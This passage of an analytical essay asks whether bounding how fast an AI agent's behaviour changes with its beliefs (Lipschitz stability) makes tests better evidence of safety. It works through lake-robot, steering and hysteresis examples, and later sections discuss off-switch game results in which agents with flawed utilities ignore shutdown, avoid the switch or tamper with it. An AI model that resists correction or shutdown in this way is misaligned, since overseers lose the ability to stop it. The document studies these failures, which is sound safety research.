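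One stable alternative permits any option that has positive probability in some equilibrium of the agent's beliefs about its own choice. It permits the time traveller to stop either general, and both options remain permitted after he makes up his mind. However, Gallow's theorem implies that this alternative violates the sure thing principle. Causal decision theory satisfies the principle but is unstable.

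## Is Lipschitz stability a useful safety target?

Softmax policies and some forms of worst-case choice make an agent's behaviour change gradually with its beliefs. A developer or regulator could require this by setting a fixed number L, such that for any two world models at distance e, the agent's policies differ by at most L × e. The protection this gives depends on the size of L and on what the bound applies to.

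### Four readings of the requirement

At temperature 10, the softmax lake robot crosses 1.8% of the time when it thinks the ice is as likely to break as to hold (p = 0.50). An auditor confirms this rate and wants to know what the robot will do if its estimate after deployment is 0.51.

The requirement could apply to action probabilities, with policies compared by total variation distance. L is then 2.5 for this robot, so a shift of 0.01 in p changes the probability of crossing by at most 0.025, and the auditor can conclude that the robot will cross at most 4.3% of the time. But a bound of 0.025 is of little use for rare disasters, because an action with a probability of one in a million under the tested model could have a probability of one in 40 under the deployed one.

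The requirement could instead limit the factor by which any action's probability changes, so that the logarithm of this factor is at most L × e. L is then 10 for the robot. A shift of 0.01 multiplies the probability of crossing by at most exp(0.1), or 1.105, so the robot crosses at most 2.0% of the time. An action with a one-in-a-million probability stays below 1.11 in a million. Differential privacy similarly guarantees that one person's data can change the probability of any published result by at most a fixed factor. Epasto and colleagues point out that McSherry and Talwar's privacy proof for softmax amounts to a Lipschitz bound of this kind. The drawback, as with softmax, is that the agent's beliefs can never lead it to rule out an action.

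For a vehicle, the requirement could apply to the physical action, such as the steering angle. The auditor can then conclude that the wheels will point within, say, one degree of where they pointed in the test, but not that the vehicle will avoid hitting anything.

Finally, the requirement could apply to the outcome, such as the expected loss to the fishing net's owner. Crossing causes the owner a loss of 30, so the bound on action probabilities implies that a shift of 0.01 in p adds at most 0.75 to the expected loss. But an outcome can also be stable when the policy isn't. For example, if two routes both spare the net, an agent can jump between them without changing the owner's loss.

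### Many steps

These guarantees weaken at very different rates when an agent acts repeatedly. Suppose two policies differ by at most 0.001 in total variation distance in every situation. We can link their random draws so that they choose the same action at least 99.9% of the time. After 1,000 steps, the probability that they have chosen different actions at least once is at most 1 - 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, so the auditor can conclude very little from this bound.

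Bounds on probability ratios multiply across actions. If no action's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(0.001), the probability of any sequence of 1,000 actions changes by at most a factor of exp(1), or about 2.7. A disaster with a probability of one in a million in the tests would then have a probability of at most about 2.7 in a million after deployment. For long tasks with rare disasters, a bound on ratios is much more informative than a bound on differences.

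Bounds on physical actions can grow exponentially. Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider a vehicle whose motion has Lipschitz constant F in its state and action, and whose steering rule has Lipschitz constant S in the state. They show that the vehicle and rule together have a constant of F(1 + S). If an error in belief also shifts each action by up to δ, it follows that two vehicles with the same starting point are at most

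δ/(1 + S) × (exp(F(1 + S)t) - 1)

apart after time t. With F = S = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.03 after one second and 110 after five. A vehicle that steers back towards its lane will do much better, but the Lipschitz constants alone don't show that.

An outcome bound can cover a whole task from the start, so it doesn't have to grow, but someone then has to prove it for the whole task.

All these calculations assume that the beliefs stay close, which they may not. Suppose two robots agree that the ice will groan with probability 0.01, but one thinks that groaning ice always breaks and the other thinks that it always holds. If they agree about everything else, their beliefs start 0.01 apart in total variation distance and are 1 apart once they hear the ice groan.

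### The argument for the target

The case for a Lipschitz requirement rests on the limits of testing:

1. An agent's world model is always slightly wrong.
2. Testers examine a system that differs slightly from the one people will use.
3. If small differences in the model can cause only small differences in behaviour, test results carry over to the deployed system with a known allowance for error.
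4. A Lipschitz bound therefore makes tests much stronger evidence of safety.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, since even the number format or the batch size can change the text a language model produces. The third follows from the definition, provided the auditor measures behaviour in a way that matters for safety.

A bound also lets a finite number of tests cover every case. For the robot at temperature 10, a test at one value of p gives the probability of crossing to within 0.05 for every value within 0.02 of p, so 25 evenly spaced tests cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Without a bound, behaviour could change completely between two tests, however close. But the number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of beliefs. If the robot's choice depended on ten separate probabilities, a grid with the same spacing would need 25¹⁰ tests, or about 95 trillion.

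In Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah and colleagues rely on a similar premise at a larger scale. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities won't make large jumps when inputs such as computing power increase gradually. This lets the company test its methods step by step and find flawed assumptions as they appear. The assumption is about how AI systems improve from one generation to the next, so it doesn't imply or require that any one system's policy is continuous in its beliefs.

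The argument's practical weakness is that an auditor may have no way to measure e, the distance between two models' beliefs, because a language model doesn't come with a readable list of its probabilities for states of the world. The auditor can change the inputs and observe the outputs, but that tests stability only for the changes tried.

### Constant policies and emergency brakes

An agent that always does the same thing meets the requirement with L = 0. This can happen by accident. *Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a noisy signal hovers around a threshold for a long time before really crossing it. An agent trained with REINFORCE, a standard algorithm, never switched back and forth, but only because it never committed to a decision, which the paper calls "inactivity rather than robust behavior".

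The obvious remedy is to require good performance as well, which sets a lower bound on L. If the lake robot must cross at least 90% of the time when the ice is certain to hold (p = 1), and at most 1% of the time at p = 0.9, then L must be at least 8.9. With many options, the trade-off between smoothness and performance that Epasto and colleagues proved for softmax-like rules raises this bound further.

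Alarms and brakes can respond quickly even with a small Lipschitz constant L, as long as the probability of danger changes a lot. When a child steps into the road, a car's probability that someone is in front of it may rise from 0.001 to 0.99 in a tenth of a second, and a car with L = 1.1 can go from not braking to braking fully in that time. A small L becomes a problem when a small probability of danger already justifies a full response. If a car should never brake at probability 0 and always brake at 0.01, L must be at least 100.

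An agent without memory can't limit sharp increases in dangerous behaviour while leaving sharp decreases unlimited. If changing its model from A to B sharply lowers its probability of crossing, then changing it from B to A raises that probability just as sharply. An agent with memory can treat the two directions differently, for instance by braking at once and speeding up again slowly.

A bound that limits the effect of small errors also limits the effect of small corrections. Xu argues that jumps are not bad in themselves, because designers can use them. When a model is nearly indifferent between a long answer and a short one, a tiny penalty for length can shift it to the short one. Under a strict Lipschitz bound, the designer would need a larger penalty, which could distort other choices. This seems a minor drawback, because the designer knows the size of the penalty and can increase it,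 whereas nobody chooses the errors.

### Steering around an obstacle

A more serious objection is that a continuous rule can be more dangerous than a discontinuous one. For example, a vehicle approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road should pass on the left if it is left of centre and on the right if it is right of centre. If the steering angle varies continuously with the vehicle's estimate of its own position, it must also take every value in between, so at some estimated position the vehicle drives straight ahead into the obstacle.

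Zou and colleagues tested this in simulation and with a warehouse robot moving at 0.3 metres per second. Under a continuous policy, the real robot avoided the obstacle when it started from either side but hit it when it started in the centre. Their method learns several candidate actions with a probability for each and takes the most probable one, so the chosen action can change abruptly. With this method, the robot avoided the obstacle from every starting position. In a second simulated task, a car had to speed up or brake to avoid another car coming from the left. Near the point where the right choice changes, the continuous policies produced an acceleration between the two.

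The dangerous starting positions in the steering simulation covered less than a centimetre, which Zou and colleagues think is why earlier studies had missed the problem. A stricter Lipschitz bound would widen this region, making the fault easier to find in tests but also making the vehicle crash more often. If the vehicle must turn at least 5 degrees left or right to miss the obstacle, and its steering angle changes by at most L degrees per metre of sideways position, then the region is at least 10/L metres wide. That is 1 centimetre at L = 1,000 and 10 centimetres at L = 100.

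A continuous policy could avoid the obstacle by always passing on the left, though vehicles that start on the right would take a longer route. Zou and colleagues prove that this is impossible if the starting positions surround the obstacle and the vehicle has to reach a goal region with no obstacle in it.

Farber, in *Instabilities of Robot Motion*, gives a short proof of a similar result for a robot on an island with a lake in the middle. The robot needs a rule that gives it a dry path from any point A to any point B. If A stays fixed while B moves once around the lake, a continuous rule must stretch the path to follow B, which adds an extra loop around the lake. But B is back where it started, so the rule must give the original path, which lacks that loop. No continuous deformation on dry land can remove the loop, so the rule must jump somewhere. In general, a continuous rule exists only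 if the space of possible positions is contractible, meaning that one can shrink it to a point within itself. Farber's results imply that the robot needs at least two separate continuous rules for an island with one lake and three for an island with two or more. With two or more lakes, tiny changes in A or B can lead to three essentially different routes for some journeys.

Randomizing removes the obstruction. Farber (*Collision Free Motion Planning on Graphs*, 2004) proves that a robot can choose at random between a few routes with probabilities that vary continuously with A and B. The minimum number of routes needed equals the minimum number of separate rules, so two are enough for one lake. Each route's probability falls to zero before the route itself would have to jump. Dranishnikov and Jauhari (*Distributional Topological Complexity and LS-category*, 2024) study a related measure for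 systems that distribute weight over several paths. The randomized robot meets the requirement for action probabilities, although its physical routes still differ completely. It must choose once and keep to that route, because a vehicle that chose again between left and right ten times a second would go roughly straight ahead.

Allowing the policy to jump isn't enough to make it safe either. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle to avoid an obstacle by steering left on one side of the centre line and right on the other. When they added small errors to the measured position, a vehicle that started on the line was repeatedly measured as being on the wrong side, so its turns cancelled out and it hit the obstacle. They note that this can happen with arbitrarily small errors.

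Their remedy uses hysteresis. They train one policy for passing on the left and another for passing on the right, each for its own region of the road, and the regions overlap by more than the expected measurement error. The vehicle keeps its current policy until it leaves that policy's region, so noise near the centre line cannot make it switch. In their tests, vehicles that started 0.055 units to either side of the line passed left or right depending on which policy they began with, and all of them cleared the obstacle. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) proves that a controller with this kind of switching avoids the obstacle and reaches the target.

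The vehicle's policy still jumps when it leaves a region, and two vehicles with identical beliefs can steer in opposite directions if their histories differ. But the outcome stays stable, because neither vehicle crashes.

### Reliable harm and large errors

A smooth policy can be reliably harmful, like that of the robot that is sure of the ice and leaves the net out of its utility. A defender of the requirement can reply that reliable harm is easier to discover. If the robot destroys nets under a wide range of beliefs, a few tests will show it, whereas an argmax robot might behave perfectly in every test and then destroy nets at a value of p that wasn't tested. But the tests reveal the harm only if someone thinks to check the nets. Otherwise, the robot can meet the requirement and keep destroying them unnoticed.

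The bound also tells us nothing about large errors, since any change in policy satisfies it once L × e reaches 1. For smaller errors, it holds even against an adversary, because it covers the worst case. With L = 2.5, an attacker who wants to change the robot's probability of crossing by 0.5 must move its estimate p by at least 0.2. This makes attacks harder only if p is hard to move, and an attacker who can replace a sensor reading may be able to move it from 0.1 to 0.99 in one step.

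### Deference to human correction

A small error in an agent's beliefs can decide whether it lets people correct it, so correction is a good test of the proposal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

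Suppose the ice is certain to hold, crossing is worth 10, and the robot assigns probability n to the owner valuing the net at 30. If she does, crossing is worth -20 in total. Acting at once is worth 10 - 30n on average. Waiting is worth 10(1 - n), because she stops the robot exactly when crossing would be bad. When n is below 1/3, acting is better than switching off, and waiting is better than acting by 20n. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

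At small n, however, waiting and acting are nearly tied. If waiting costs 1, the robot waits only when n is above 0.05. If waiting is free but the owner wrongly stops one harmless crossing in ten, it waits only when n is above about 0.048. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse a robot whose belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to wait is

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) - |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the robot).

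The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises. The robot's best choice switches where this expression crosses zero. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that a robot that is too confident, with too small a σ, will be hard to correct. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

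Smoothness helps a little near the threshold. Suppose waiting lowers the robot's utility by 1, and the robot believes n is 0.04 when the evidence supports 0.06. An argmax robot acts without asking the owner, but would have waited with the right belief. A softmax robot at temperature 1 waits 45% of the time instead of 55%. The error makes little difference to the softmax robot's behavior, but even with the right belief it acts without asking almost half the time.

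Smoothness doesn't help with errors that look small to a programmer but are large in utility. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) A robot chooses between a path worth 1 and a path worth 2 - 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In one robot in ten, a sign error turns the second value into 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the second path is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that path whatever the human says. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the path is actually worth -50. This lowers the average by 2.5, more than the human can gain in the other cases.

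A single wrong character has changed the value of one path by 104. The temperature would have to be about 260 to keep such an error from changing a softmax robot's probability of choosing either path by more than 0.1. At that temperature, a robot with correct code that knows θ is 1 would still take the path worth -50 about 45% of the time.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey. Hard-coding it to obey makes the game worth playing again, unless the robot can avoid the place where the human can press the switch. Carey also considers giving the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. This makes it indifferent to the switch, so a tiny penalty for avoiding the switch makes it accept shutdown, and a tiny reward makes it avoid shutdown. Softmax would remove this jump by having the robot avoid the switch about half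 the time in both cases. Having the robot defer whenever it is indifferent doesn't work either, because it would be indifferent wherever it could be shut down and would defer in all those situations, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on the whole reward function and prior being correct. Under a wide range of errors, the robot should have no incentive to disable this module and a small incentive to keep it. This requires a margin in favour of keeping the off switch that is wide enough to survive large errors, and a Lipschitz bound doesn't provide one.

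*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the Alignment Forum, changes other assumptions of the off-switch game and finds that deference often fails. For example, a robot that plays 100 rounds may ignore a shutdown order after its first proposal because it could still propose something better. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down" restores deference. If asking carries a penalty, the robot sometimes acts without asking, but the post argues that a robot that asks before picking up every mug would be useless. It adds that agents that fail to defer typically pause or act cautiously and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human rejected. Deference may therefore fail abruptly while the harm stays small, which is another reason to measure outcomes.

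### Does softmax weaken the usual arguments about AI risk?

Some people in online debates about AI alignment think standard arguments about AI risk depend on argmax. One commenter argues that capable AI systems won't use argmax, because estimates of distant results are so uncertain that the highest one mostly reflects noise, and that something like softmax handles this uncertainty better. On this view, long-range plans converge on keeping many options open, whatever the utility function, so small errors in the utility function lose their effect instead of leading to disaster.

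Another participant replies that an AI with a flawed utility function would still resist shutdown. If the AI expects far more utility from continuing than from shutting down, softmax gives continuing a probability close to 1. The participant adds that if softmax turns out to make AI systems competitive, the argument that competitive systems are dangerous applies to softmax instead.

The reply about shutdown is correct when the gap in expected utility is large compared with the temperature. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a result about agents that simply maximize expected reward. In its model, shutdown gives zero reward forever, while tampering gives more than twice the highest normal reward at every later step. If the highest normal reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, tampering is worth at least 198 more than shutdown. A softmax agent at temperature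 10 would then choose shutdown over tampering at most about once in 400 million decisions.

The point about noise is partly right. With 1,000 equally good options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation 1, argmax picks an option whose value is overestimated by about 3.2 on average. Softmax at temperature 1 reduces this to about 1, but it still favours overestimated options, and more strongly at lower temperatures. Keeping options open is hardly reassuring about shutdown, because being switched off removes all of an agent's options.

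### Rival targets

Other requirements address near-ties more directly. The table applies five of them to the lake robot. The outcome limit assumes that the designer knows about the net.

| Requirement | Where behaviour jumps | Owner's expected loss when the ice is certain to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound (softmax, T = 10) | nowhere | 22 |
| Cross only with a margin of at least 5 | p = 0.95 | 30 |
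| Ask a person if the margin is below 5 | p = 0.85 and 0.95 | 30 |
| Start crossing at 0.95, stop at 0.85 | p = 0.85 or 0.95, depending on history | 30 |
| Limit the owner's expected loss to 3 | p = 0.90, from 0% to 10% crossing | 3 |

A minimum margin ensures that the robot crosses only when small errors in its world model couldn't make crossing a mistake by its own utility function. This rule requires a safe default for all other cases. The lake robot has one, but a driver already on a railway crossing does not.

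If the agent asks a person when its options are nearly tied, that person may know about something its utility leaves out. At p = 0.9499, the robot asks whether to cross, and the owner can save the net by refusing, but at p = 0.9501 it crosses without asking. A tiny error can put the robot on the wrong side of this new boundary between asking and not asking, as Lamport's argument about defaults would predict. The designer could make the owner's expected loss continuous by having the probability of asking fall gradually from 1 to 0 as the margin grows from 3 to 7. But the robot would still never ask when it was sure the ice would hold, which is when it is most certain to destroy the net.

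Switching with memory prevents rapid reversals. *Eureka* (2026) uses it in a system of AI agents that switches between general and specialised ways of working. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a gap between the thresholds for switching in each direction guarantees a minimum time between switches. If the estimate moves by at most v per second and the thresholds are w apart, a reversal takes at least w/v seconds. This delay gives people time to notice a switch and respond, although the first switch can still do irreversible damage.

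Limits on outcomes come closest to what people want from a safety requirement. They permit harmless jumps, such as switching from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, and they rule out smooth policies that fail, such as the controller in Doyle's example. But somebody must specify the outcome. The fragility measure in robust satisficing covers only the losses that the agent counts. A quantilizer's bound covers losses that nobody has listed, but only relative to a base distribution that people have reason to trust.
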